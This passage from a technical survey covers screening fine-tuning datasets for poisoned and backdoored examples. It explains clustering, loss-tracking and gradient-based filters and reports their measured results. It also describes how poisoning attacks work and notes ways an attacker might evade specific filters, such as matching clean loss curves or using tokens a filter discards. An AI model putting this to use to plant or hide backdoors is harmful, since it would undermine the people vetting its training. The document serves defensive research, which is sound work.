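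Detection was difficult partly because the agent opened examples one at a time and could easily miss an attack that made up 1% of a file. When the agent could also query the models, giving it summaries of every part of the dataset, written by other copies of a model, raised detection from 20.3% to 43.7% at a 1% false positive rate. A screener using a judge should therefore ensure that the judge covers the entire dataset.

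### Clustering what a trained model computes

The last group of screens compares examples by their representations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes for them in one of its layers. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and CUBE all begin by training a model on the suspect data, including any poison. They therefore take more compute than the other checks, and they fall between cleaning by content and studying how a model learns. The trained model can be a smaller substitute for the one the team plans to fine-tune.

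The training step is necessary because clustering the raw inputs often doesn't separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, clustered raw images of handwritten digits and detected the poisoned ones with an F1 of 15.8%. When they clustered the representations from a model trained on the same images, F1 was almost 100%. A classifier that has learned a backdoor represents the trigger strongly because the trigger predicts the poisoned label so well.

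#### Activation clustering

One of their experiments used film reviews. They added the signature "travelerthehorse" to some positive reviews, labelled those reviews negative and trained a classifier on the full set. They then ran the training reviews through the classifier and recorded the last hidden layer's activations for each. For each label separately, they compressed each review's activations to ten numbers and split the reviews into two groups with k-means, which assigns each example to the group with the nearest centre.

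The reviews labelled negative split into groups of 4,798 and 479. In the smaller group, the main topic words included the signature along with "good" and "fun", which are odd words for negative reviews. The classifier gave both groups the same label, but it recognised ordinary negative reviews by their negative language and the poisoned ones by positive language plus the signature.

K-means produces two groups even when there is no poison, so the screener needs a way to tell whether either group is poisoned. Chen and colleagues suggest three tests. The simplest is to compare sizes, because clean classes usually split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while poison tends to form a small group. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how distinct the two groups are. The third, which worked best, is to train a new model without the suspect group and then use it to classify that group.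 If the new model assigns most of the group's examples to a single other class, they are probably poisoned.

These tests poisoned 10% to 33% of a class. A few dozen poisoned examples among many thousands are harder to detect, because splitting the clean examples by topic may reduce the distances within groups more than separating the poisoned examples would.

#### Spectral signatures

In place of groups, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which the representations vary most. For each label, they subtract the average representation R̄ from each example's representation R(xᵢ) and find v, the direction of greatest variance (the top singular vector of the centred data). Each example's score is

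τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

Given an expected maximum of ε poisoned examples, the method removes the 1.5ε highest-scoring examples from each label and trains a new model on the rest.

Suppose that clean and poisoned examples each have a variance of 1 in every direction, that 5% are poisoned, and that the centres of the two groups are 4 units apart. The gap adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 4² = 0.76 to the variance along the line between the centres. No other direction has as much variance, so v points along that line. The average score is about 15 for poisoned examples and about 1 for clean ones.

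If the clean examples also differ by topic, with a variance of 4 in some other direction, v follows that direction and the method removes the examples on the most unusual topics. This happens more easily when poison is rare, because at 0.1% poison the gap adds only 0.016 to the variance. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if the squared distance between their centres is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group and ε is now the poisoned share. That means a distance of about 11σ at 5% poison and 77σ at 0.1%. The method can succeed at shorter distances, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

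On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 5,000 per label, they added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label. In most runs fewer than ten survived the filter. In the worst run, 57 of 250 survived. The model in that run had learned the backdoor less well than usual, which also made the poisoned images less distinct. Even with those 57 images left in, the attack worked only 2% of the time after retraining. The filter also removes a lot of clean data. With 250 poisoned images in one of ten labels, removing 375 from every label discards 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean. That did little harm to accuracy on CIFAR-10, but in a support dataset the same filter could easily remove the only question in Welsh.

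#### CUBE

Cui and colleagues designed CUBE for text. It trains a model on the suspect data, then compresses the model's final representations to ten dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together. It then finds dense clusters with HDBSCAN, which does not require the number of clusters in advance. CUBE keeps the largest cluster for each label and discards everything else, on the assumption that poisoned examples are a minority.

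The table gives the attack success rate on film reviews after each filter, with 10% of the training set poisoned.

| Trigger | No filter | ONION | BKI | CUBE | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 30% | 16% | 16% | 12% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 50% | 34% | 24% | 15% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 89% | 88% | 46% | 32% |
| Writing style | 77% | 83% | 82% | 22% | 29% |

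The last column is above zero because even a clean model misclassifies some of the altered reviews. CUBE comes close to the clean model's rate for most triggers and is the only one of the three filters that works against structure and style triggers. However, its final step treats every small cluster as poison. Zhao and colleagues report that CUBE discards many good examples from several clean datasets.

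#### When the groups do not separate

All three methods first sort examples by label, but most instruction data have no labels. A screener can cluster all the responses together, but the largest clusters will probably reflect topics or formats.

These defences also depend on the trained model representing poisoned examples differently from clean ones, and attackers can prevent that. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) created poisoned images whose representations were close to those of the class under attack. It then tested spectral signatures on 100 of these images mixed with 700 clean ones, specifying which class to examine. The defence flagged 135 images in each test, but for most pairs of classes none of them was poisoned.

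Similar problems arise with code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts spectral signatures to backdoors in code models, again starting with a model trained on the supplied data. But in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) poisoned the data without a trigger by replacing secure code with insecure code that did the same job and leaving the description unchanged. Across three code models, neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering could separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

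### Examples that look ordinary

Reading the code is more promising for that attack, because the vulnerability is in the text. Improta ran Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for known unsafe patterns, over the training set. Semgrep needs no model and runs quickly, but it missed some insecure examples and flagged some secure ones. Content checks generally work best when someone can describe in advance what a bad example contains. Instructions for making a weapon and a string of nonsense words are easier to describe than a subtle security flaw.

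Other examples have no harmful content to detect. In one attack that Egler and colleagues tested, the training data paired a system prompt about an obedient assistant with harmless requests and helpful answers. After training, the same prompt made the model comply with harmful requests. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on harmless lists and maths problems also weakened refusals. A judge strict enough to remove such examples would also remove much of the useful data.

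The effect of an example also depends on what the model has already learned. A maths problem that barely changes one model may noticeably weaken another's refusals, but a filter that uses only the text gives it the same score for both.

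## Tracking loss and confidence for each example during training

Of two examples that look equally ordinary, a model may predict one response well after a single epoch and still get the other wrong after five. Someone who controls the training run, or has its checkpoints, can measure this difference by tracking each example's loss over the course of training. This takes little compute and is good at exposing label errors. It is less reliable for detecting backdoors, because a model may learn them either faster or more slowly than clean data.

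### What to log

To start with, it is enough to record one row per example per epoch, with the example's identifier, the epoch, the loss, and whether the model's preferred answer matches the recorded one. Training code already computes a loss for each batch, but it does so just before updating the weights, so examples early in the epoch are evaluated on a less trained model than those at the end. To compare examples fairly, the screener can run the whole dataset through the model after each epoch with the weights fixed. This pass needs no gradients, so it takes about a third of the compute of a training epoch. Dropout and data augmentation, which randomly alter the network or the input, should be turned off during this pass.

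In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) measured each example once per epoch. They note that measuring every few steps would also work if one ignores the first few steps, before training stabilizes.

A classifier assigns one probability to the recorded label, while a language model assigns one to each token of the response. Multiplying the token probabilities penalises long responses. For example, 200 tokens at 0.9 each have a product of less than one in a billion. Averaging the loss over tokens avoids this problem, and the exponential of minus that average (one divided by the perplexity) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

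An average can hide a short payload, though, such as the command that Pallakonda and colleagues added to each poisoned conversation. If the command takes up 20 of 400 tokens and the loss on each of those 20 falls by 2, the average falls by only 0.1, so the token losses are worth keeping too. For 100,000 responses of 400 tokens, there are 40 million losses per epoch, which take up about 80 megabytes at two bytes each.

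### Turning the log into scores

Let pₑ be the probability that the model gives the recorded label after epoch e, and E the number of epochs. Swayamdipta and colleagues define an example's confidence as the mean of these probabilities and its variability as their standard deviation:

μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ

σ = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pₑ − μ)²]

"Confidence" always refers to the recorded label, even when that label is wrong. If the model assigns high probability to a different label, confidence is low.

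A forgetting event occurs when the model classifies an example correctly after one epoch and wrongly after a later one. Correctness is the share of epochs in which the model's answer matches the recorded label. The margin is the model's raw score for the recorded label minus its highest raw score for any other label, usually averaged over epochs. It is negative when another label has a higher score. The area under the loss curve is the sum of the example's losses over the epochs.

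Suppose a company trains a model to sort support tickets into "billing" and "technical". One ticket is an ordinary billing question with the right label. Another is a billing question that a clerk marked "technical". A third is a complaint that the payment page crashes, for which either label would be reasonable.

| Ticket | Probability of recorded label, epochs 1–5 | Confidence | Variability | Forgetting events | Mean margin | Area under loss curve |
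|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0 | 2.48 | 0.48 |
| Mislabelled | 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0 | −1.98 | 10.70 |
| Ambiguous | 0.30, 0.80, 0.35, 0.85, 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 2 | 0.29 | 3.44 |

For the ordinary ticket, the five probabilities add up to 4.55, so their mean is 0.91. Their squared distances from that mean add up to 0.017. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.06.

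The mislabelled ticket has no forgetting events because the model never learned it, so a count of forgetting events alone would not distinguish it from the ordinary one. Variability would not either, since it is low for both. Confidence, margin and loss area all separate the two clearly and often rank examples similarly. On a standard dataset for finding names in text, *DynClean* (2025) reports a large overlap between low-margin and low-confidence examples. Loss area is most sensitive to probabilities close to zero because it sums logarithms.

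### Why label errors are hard to learn

Swayamdipta and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model, to plot confidence against variability for every example in four classification datasets. They called this plot a data map. Most examples had high confidence and low variability, and they called these easy to learn. They called a smaller group with low confidence and low variability hard to learn, and examples with high variability ambiguous. The three tickets above would fall into these three regions.

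"Dataset Cartography" tested the effect of label errors by flipping 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 commonsense puzzles, and retraining the model. The flipped examples moved towards low confidence. A simple classifier that used only the confidence score separated flipped from unflipped examples with an F1 of 100%, while one that used only variability reached 70%. The test was easy because the flipped examples were all ones the model had found easy, and the two groups were balanced.

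The check on natural errors is more informative. The same approach, applied to the original labels of SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, flagged about 15,000 of roughly 500,000 examples. Two of the researchers then relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. They found that 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others. On WinoGrande, the figures were 67% and 13%.

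Label errors gather in this region because the rest of the dataset contradicts them. Hundreds of correctly labelled billing questions teach the model to answer "billing", and each step on them lowers the probability of "technical" for the mislabelled ticket too. Only the ticket's own gradient consistently pushes the other way. The model eventually fits such an example by memorising its particular details, which takes time, and given enough epochs its loss may become as low as any other. (A low-rank adapter has less room for memorising, and the loss on a label error may even rise.)

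Difficult or rare examples with correct labels can also have low confidence. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) tracked test images while a chest X-ray classifier trained. Three images of collapsed lungs stood out for their low mean probability, and all three came from the scanner with the most uneven mix of diagnoses. *Radial-Angular Geometry for Reliable Update Diagnosis in Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) found that image-label filters generally flagged more hard but correct examples as the training data shrank. With 20% of the data, two of the filters had false positive rates of 46% and 49% on these examples. This matters when screening fine-tuning datasets because they are often small.

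Deleting every hard example could also make the model worse. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained only on the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande, accuracy on a related test from another source was 87.6%, compared with 86.0% for the full dataset. The hardest third gave 87.2%. Mandal (2025), in *When is dataset cartography ineffective?*, found little such benefit when training ELECTRA-small to pick out answers from passages. None of the easy, ambiguous or hard subsets beat random subsets of the same size on the ordinary validation set or on one of two sets of deliberately misleading passages, though the hard subset did slightly better on the other. Mandal did not test for label errors, so these results give no reason to doubt that such errors tend to have low confidence.

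### Why backdoors can be easy to learn

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found the opposite pattern with backdoored images. They made nine versions of CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the images poisoned by a different attack, and trained an image classifier on each version. In all nine, the average loss fell much faster on backdoored images than on clean ones. In six, the loss on backdoored images was nearly zero after two epochs. Raising the poisoning rate made it fall even faster.

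Backdoored examples reinforce one another, unlike scattered label errors. Each pairs the same trigger with the same label, so their gradients tend to point in similar directions. A trigger such as a small patch in the corner of an image is also far simpler than the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. Adding more poisoned examples adds more of these similar gradients to each epoch.

Suppose the ticket dataset also has a backdoor, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99 to one triggered ticket's label. Its confidence is 0.99 and its loss area is 0.07, even lower than the ordinary ticket's 0.48. If the screener sorts the dataset by loss, the mislabelled ticket will be near the top and the triggered one near the bottom, with most of the clean data in between. A rule that removes only high-loss examples would delete the label errors and keep the backdoor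 examples.

The screener also can't assume that all backdoors have low loss. Wan and colleagues' filter, for instance, caught wrong-label poison by its high loss, though it was much less effective once the model had learned the poison. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, found both high-loss and low-loss poison among seven image attacks. One attack, which blends faint random noise into the image, was harder to learn than clean data at a low poisoning rate and easier at a high one. An attacker can therefore change how the loss of poisoned examples compares with that of clean ones by planting more of them.

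Removing the lowest-loss examples is also unreliable by itself. Li, Koren and colleagues point out that some backdoored images can have high loss even when their average loss is low, and that several of the stronger attacks still succeeded when only 50 or 100 backdoored images remained. After about 20 epochs, many clean images also have low loss.

Their defence keeps the two groups apart for longer. During the first 20 of 100 epochs, it replaces an example's loss ℓ with

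sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where γ is 0.5. Above this threshold, training lowers the loss as usual. Below it, the sign changes and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the recorded label, so clean examples tend to hover around that level. Backdoored examples fall so quickly that they tend to get past the threshold anyway. The defence then takes the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and, for the remaining epochs, trains the model to raise its loss on them while it learns the rest normally.

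Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. The 1% subset was enough even when half the dataset was poisoned, although two of the four attacks tested then still succeeded more than 25% of the time. Attacks that blended a pattern into the whole image were among the harder to remove, perhaps because clean photographs contain similar patterns.

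A 1% subset suits a dataset in which several per cent of the examples are poisoned. If an attacker plants 50 examples in a fine-tuning set of 100,000, the lowest 1% will contain at least 950 clean examples, and the defence would train the model to do badly on all of them.

### Spreading out from the most confident examples

For text, He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, used low loss only as a starting point. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, for three epochs on four classification datasets with 20% poison. For each example they averaged an inverse probability over the epochs:

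(1/E) Σₑ 1/(1 − pₑ)

This expression magnifies differences between probabilities close to 1. Suppose one example has probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999, and another has 0.97, 0.98 and 0.98. The second has a slightly higher ordinary confidence score (0.977 versus 0.963), but the first has a much higher inverse score (370 versus 44). An example can thus get a high inverse score even if the model needed an epoch or two to become extremely sure of it.

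SEEP takes the 1% of examples with the highest inverse scores as seeds. It finds each seed's five nearest neighbours in the model's final hidden layer and adds them to the suspect set. It repeats the search from the enlarged set, and stops when the new neighbours lie, on average, in regions where the seeds are too sparse. The method needs no trusted clean data, but it assumes that poisoned examples have similar representations in the model.

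He, Xu and colleagues compared SEEP with a filter that removed the same number of examples using training dynamics alone, to see how much the second step contributes. They used two attacks, one that inserted a fixed sentence and one that replaced words with synonyms. The datasets were SST-2, which contains film reviews, and QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a passage answers a question. The figures are attack success rates after retraining.

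| Dataset and trigger | No defence | Dynamics alone | SEEP | Model trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, inserted sentence | 100% | 4.1% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| SST-2, synonyms | 97.7% | 95.6% | 29.4% | 22.4% |
| QNLI, inserted sentence | 100% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| QNLI, synonyms | 99.2% | 48.8% | 15.6% | 13.4% |

Training dynamics alone were enough to detect examples poisoned with an inserted sentence, a trigger the model learned at once. They were almost no help in detecting examples poisoned with synonyms on SST-2. He, Xu and colleagues suggest that the model took longer to connect this subtler trigger with its label. The neighbour search still found most of the synonym examples, missing 9.5% of them and wrongly flagging 5.7% of the clean data.

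SEEP's results depend heavily on the choice of seeds. Choosing them by ordinary confidence let in a few clean examples, and the search spread from those too. Against the synonym attack on QNLI, this wrongly flagged 88% of the clean data, compared with 0.5% when seeds were chosen by inverse scores. Even with good seeds, the share of clean examples discarded varied by dataset. On AG News, a set of news articles, it averaged about 13%.

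At a 1% poisoning rate, the lowest tested, SEEP cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 84% to 26% on SST-2 and from 95% to 30% on QNLI. At that rate, there are about as many seeds as poisoned examples. If far fewer examples were poisoned, most seeds would have to be clean, so the neighbour search would start mostly from clean examples. Someone screening the data could use fewer seeds, but would have to guess how many.

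### Comparing loss curves with trusted examples

The method of Alex and colleagues, called BaDLoss, does not assume that poison has either high or low loss. It starts with 250 examples known to be clean, called probes, and trains a model on these and the suspect data together. After each of 30 epochs it records every example's loss, so that an example becomes a list of 30 numbers. The distance between two such lists is the ordinary straight-line distance:

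d(s, g) = √[Σₑ (sₑ − gₑ)²]

An example's score is its average distance from the 50 probes with the most similar curves. BaDLoss removes the 40% of examples with the highest scores and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. It skips any epoch in which the average loss jumps to more than twice its recent level, because several attacks at once can make training unstable.

Alex and colleagues developed BaDLoss for datasets that contain several backdoors at once, possibly from different attackers. They put seven attacks into CIFAR-10, affecting about 8% of the images, and six into GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, affecting about 10%. They chose the method's settings on CIFAR-10 and reused them on GTSRB.

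| Defence | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, GTSRB | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% | 97.1% |
| Activation clustering | 83.2% | 88.8% | 91.8% | 97.8% |
| Spectral signatures | 46.4% | 80.8% | 90.8% | 96.6% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 63.9% | 86.2% | 90.7% | 97.1% |
| BaDLoss | 8.0% | 10.3% | 88.4% | 94.8% |

Unlearning proved unstable in this test, so a modified version of Anti-Backdoor Learning instead removed the 15% of examples with the lowest loss and retrained the model. On CIFAR-10, this version worked against some attacks but not others. It cut the success rate of an attack hidden in the image's frequencies from almost 100% to 15%, but an attack using a small checkerboard patch still succeeded 94% of the time.

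With all the attacks present, the frequency attack still succeeded against BaDLoss 49% of the time on GTSRB, and an attack with correct labels succeeded 34% of the time on CIFAR-10. When Alex and colleagues tested one attack at a time on GTSRB, the average attack success rate was 33% with BaDLoss and 10% with Neural Cleanse, an older defence.

It also removes a lot of good data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, of which about 4,000 were poisoned. Removing 40% discards 20,000 images, so precision was at most 20%. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples with 50 poisoned ones, the same rule would have a precision of at most 1.25%. Alex and colleagues warn that the method may be especially likely to flag minority classes. The scoring rule adds to this risk, because a rare example with an unusual loss curve gets a low score only if 50 probes are similar to it. If only three of the 250 probes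 are in Welsh, the average for a Welsh example will mostly reflect its distance from English probes.

Straight-line distance is also better at finding examples the model learns slowly than those it learns quickly. Loss can't fall below zero, so an example the model learns at once can't be far from a fairly easy probe. With the ordinary ticket as the only probe, the mislabelled ticket is at a distance of 4.74, the ambiguous one at 1.59 and the triggered one at 0.23. A screener could use the logarithm of each loss, which gives the mislabelled and triggered tickets distances of 7.4 and 4.2. Ranking quickly and slowly learned examples separately would also help, but the screener would then have two lists to inspect.

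An attacker who can see the dataset can evade BaDLoss more directly. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker can choose the trigger and the number of poisoned examples so that the poisoned examples' loss curves resemble those of clean data.

### Tests on generative models

All of these results on backdoors come from classifiers. He, Xu and colleagues repeated the synonym test with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B and got success rates of 7.7% to 18.3% after filtering, but the models were still choosing between labels. More recent work on label errors also mostly studies classifiers. In *LoCaTE*, Chentouf, Zhang and Ghassemi (2025) propose filters for this setting based on consistency across training epochs. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* reports an F1 of around 80% on medical images even when 60% to 80% of the labels are wrong.

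Hanafi, Jindal and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on generative models in *Identifying Noise in Human-Created Datasets using Training Dynamics from Generative Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for 20 epochs on three datasets in which they had changed 5% or 10% of the labels. They then ranked the examples by several measures and checked the 10% ranked hardest to learn.

| Ranking | Wrong labels among those checked, QNLI | OpenBookQA | MELD |
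|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8% | 4% | 9% |
| Mean confidence | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Variability | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Correctness | 34% | 11% | 42% |

Correctness was the best measure on all three datasets, though its lead was small on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Mean confidence did worse than chance on QNLI, which Hanafi and colleagues attribute to the unreliable confidence scores of generative models. Another reason may be that they measure the model's confidence in the answer it generated, whereas Swayamdipta and colleagues measure the probability of the recorded label. Under Hanafi and colleagues' definition, a mislabelled question looks easy if GPT-2 confidently gives the right answer. The poor result therefore does not rule out using the probability of the recorded response, which anyone with a language model's weights can compute.

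Free-form text also requires a way to decide whether an answer is correct. Hanafi and colleagues trained GPT-2 to rewrite questions from a conversation so they made sense on their own, and used a larger model, Llama-3-70B, to judge whether each rewrite matched the annotator's. On one dataset of 300 examples, serious errors in the original question were only 5% more common at the bottom of the ranking than at the top. The method did much better on a classification task with real annotations, where a researcher found 52 faulty examples among the bottom 100 and one among the top 100.

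Hanafi and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to larger models, and they looked for annotation errors rather than planted poison. Wan and colleagues' loss filter is more relevant to poisoned instruction datasets, but their attack targeted judgements of whether a text was positive or negative. Evidence for these measures is therefore much weaker for backdoors that change a long response, such as code with one dangerous line.

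### Training for one epoch

Large language models are often fine-tuned for only one epoch (E = 1), so measuring at the end of each epoch gives one measurement per example. Confidence is then a single probability, variability is always zero, and correctness can only be 0 or 1. A forgetting event is impossible because it takes at least two measurements, and the area under the loss curve is just the final loss.

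The losses that the training code computes during training are no substitute. In a single epoch, it computes each example's loss before the model has trained on that example, so the loss measures how well the model can already predict it from earlier data. Two identical examples could get different losses because one came at step 10 and the other at step 900.

A better approach is to save perhaps ten checkpoints within the epoch and run every example through each. Each pass takes about a third of an epoch's compute, so ten passes add more than three times the compute of the original training. Running only a random sample of examples takes less compute, but if there are only a few dozen poisoned examples, the sample is likely to miss many of them.

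If the screener also has the batch order, these checkpoints can help distinguish triggered examples from random label errors in a way that a longer run may hide. Halfway through the epoch, the model has trained on about half of the triggered examples. If it has learned the trigger from them, its loss will already be low on the triggered examples it has yet to see. Learning one random label error doesn't help the model predict another, so its loss on the unseen errors should stay high. This prediction is based on how models learn the two kinds of data and still needs testing on single-epoch runs. Even SEEP, which used one of the shorter training runs, trained for three epochs.

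## Comparing the gradients of individual examples

An example's loss is a single number, and very different examples can have the same loss. An example's gradient contains much more information because it has a separate value for every weight. Gradient filters flag examples whose gradients differ from the rest. They usually compute these gradients on the base model, so the screener can remove poisoned examples before training starts.

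### A forerunner in image classification

*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023) introduces AGPD, a method that uses gradients to find poisoned images. It needs a model already trained on the suspect data and at least one trusted image per class. For each training image, AGPD computes a gradient with respect to a hidden layer's activations, not the model's weights. This gradient describes how changes in those activations would affect the score for the image's recorded class. AGPD then measures the angle between this gradient and that of a trusted image from the same class.

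The angles are fairly similar within an ordinary class but vary much more in a class that a backdoor targets, because the network assigns the same label to two very different kinds of image. AGPD flags classes with an unusually wide spread of angles and removes the images in them that are far from the trusted one.

Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, with ten trusted images per class, AGPD caught 96.7% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. Spectral signatures caught 10.7% and activation clustering 6.6%. The test put activation clustering at a disadvantage, because the method is designed for poisoned examples that are a minority of their class. In most of the attacks, 10% of the whole dataset was poisoned and had the same label, so poisoned images made up about half of that class. But the poisoned images were also more distinct in the gradients than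 in the activations. For one simple patch trigger, the silhouette score was 0.66 for gradients and 0.53 for activations.

AGPD can't be applied directly to a chat model, whose responses don't belong to a fixed set of classes.

### GraCeFul

Filters for language models often use the gradient of the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama-2-7B, this matrix has 32,000 rows, one per token, and 4,096 columns. Its gradient takes little compute because the layer is at the end of the network, so backpropagation doesn't have to go through the other layers.

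Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, cluster these gradients. Their method, GraCeFul, has four steps:

1. Compute the output-layer gradient for each training example separately. For Llama-2-7B, this gives about 131 million numbers per example.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of waves, and keep only the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction. This leaves about 2 million numbers.
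3. Reduce these to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the examples vary most.
4. Group the examples by the angles between their lists of 32 numbers, merging similar groups until two remain, and delete the smaller group.

Wu and colleagues chose the cosine transform because earlier work had found that models learn backdoors faster than ordinary tasks at low frequencies. A backdoor links many different inputs to one response, which is a simpler pattern than giving each question its own answer.

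It is unclear whether the transform matters for this reason. Low frequencies describe broad shapes in a photograph because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. But neighbouring rows of an output layer belong to tokens with consecutive numbers in the vocabulary, and these tokens may have little in common. The transform by itself leaves the angles between gradients unchanged, so it affects the clusters only because GraCeFul then discards some of the frequencies. A random projection to the same size might work just as well. Wu and colleagues tried other layers and clustering algorithms but did not report a test without the transform.

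The tests of GraCeFul used two 7-billion-parameter models and four question-answering datasets with 10% of the examples poisoned. GraCeFul caught at least 97.8% of the poisoned examples on three of the datasets and 87% to 89% on the fourth, WebQA. Judging by the F1 scores, nearly everything it flagged was poisoned.

WebQA has 3,401 training examples, about 340 of which were poisoned in these tests, so roughly 40 poisoned examples remained after filtering. Even so, the attack success rate after training was zero. Other attacks discussed earlier succeeded with a few dozen poisoned examples, so 40 may not be harmless under different training settings.

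GraCeFul also needs a lot of memory, because it compares all the gradients with one another. Even after the second step, 5,000 examples take up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per number. On one dataset, filtering took 40 minutes, compared with 114 for CUBE and 252 for ordinary training.

### GradSentry

GradSentry, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in May 2026, scores each example by itself. It starts from the same output-layer gradient but measures how many directions the gradient is spread across.

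Any matrix can be broken down into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. If one singular value is much larger than the others, the example mostly pushes the weights in a single direction. GradSentry calculates the 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆, and divides each by their total to get shares pⱼ that add up to 1. The example's score is the entropy of these shares, divided by its largest possible value:

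H = −(1/ln 16) Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

The score is called normalised spectral entropy. It is 0 if only one singular value is non-zero and 1 if all 16 are equal. Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of 0.23, and four equal shares give 0.5. Multiplying the whole gradient by ten does not change the score, so it does not measure how strongly the example pushes on the weights.

Zhao and colleagues expected poisoned examples to have high scores. They reasoned that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model has already learned, while a poisoned one must both preserve normal behaviour and link the trigger to the malicious response.

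To choose a threshold, GradSentry draws a smooth curve of how common each score is in the dataset. If the curve has two clear peaks, GradSentry puts the threshold at the lowest point between them and flags every example that scores above it. Otherwise, it sets the threshold at 0.7.

To save time, GradSentry also keeps only the first eighth of the gradient's rows and columns. GraCeFul keeps the same fraction, but only after the cosine transform has mixed information from the whole matrix into that part. GradSentry cuts the gradient directly, so for Llama-2-7B it discards the rows for all but the first 4,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. An attacker might therefore be able to lower the score by writing the malicious response with tokens from the discarded rows, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

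### Results on poisoned data

Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry with Llama-2-7B on the same four datasets as Wu and colleagues: WebQA, FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ. They poisoned 10% of each training set in four ways. The triggers were a few rare tokens, a fixed sentence, a combination of words in different parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. The table gives the range over the four attacks.

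| Dataset | GradSentry recall | GradSentry F1 | GraCeFul recall | GraCeFul F1 | CUBE recall | CUBE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 70–73% | 89–90% | 94–95% | 100% | 49–53% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 99.8–99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37–40% |
| CoQA | 100% | 99.6–99.7% | 99–100% | 99.5–100% | 98–100% | 31–50% |
| NQ | 100% | 97.4–97.7% | 98–99.6% | 99.2–99.8% | 100% | 35–71% |

GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 tests. On WebQA, it flagged about 250 to 300 clean examples along with the 340 poisoned ones, so its precision was only 54% to 58%. Losing those clean examples did little harm, since accuracy after training stayed within two percentage points of the unfiltered model's. CUBE, which clusters hidden states, flagged far more clean data on most datasets.

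ONION, which removes odd words from prompts, can be compared only by its effect on the final model. After ONION, the attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time in 11 of the 16 tests, including all four with the biblical style. ONION also lowered accuracy by 8 to 25 percentage points. After filtering with GradSentry or CUBE, no attack succeeded, and with GraCeFul the highest success rate was 0.3%.

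GradSentry was the fastest of the three filters. On CoQA with the fixed-sentence trigger it took 179 seconds, compared with 584 for GraCeFul and 739 for CUBE. It also worked on samples too small for the clustering methods to run.

GradSentry was much less sensitive to the proportion of poisoned data than the clustering methods were. Its recall stayed at 100% as that proportion rose from 1% to 90%. Once more than half the data were poisoned, the average F1 of GraCeFul and CUBE fell to 50% or less, while GradSentry's was 98.8%. GraCeFul always deletes the smaller of its two groups, so when most of the data are poisoned, it deletes the clean examples even if it has separated them perfectly.

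Zhao and colleagues report the same recall and F1 when they fine-tune all the weights as when they train an adapter. The scores match to the second decimal place because GradSentry runs before training and never uses the adapter. The match shows that the filter can be used with either kind of training, but it doesn't provide a second test of the detection method. (Computing the same score from the adapter's own gradients worked much less well.)

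### Results on clean data

People screening a dataset usually don't know whether it contains poisoned examples, so a filter should keep most of the examples in a clean one. Zhao and colleagues ran all three filters on unpoisoned versions of the datasets and measured the share of examples each one kept.

| Dataset | GradSentry | GraCeFul | CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 89.36% | 52.46% | 79.45% |
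| FreebaseQA | 99.94% | 95.70% | 66.16% |
| CoQA | 99.94% | 77.64% | 56.76% |
| NQ | 99.42% | 91.66% | 91.16% |
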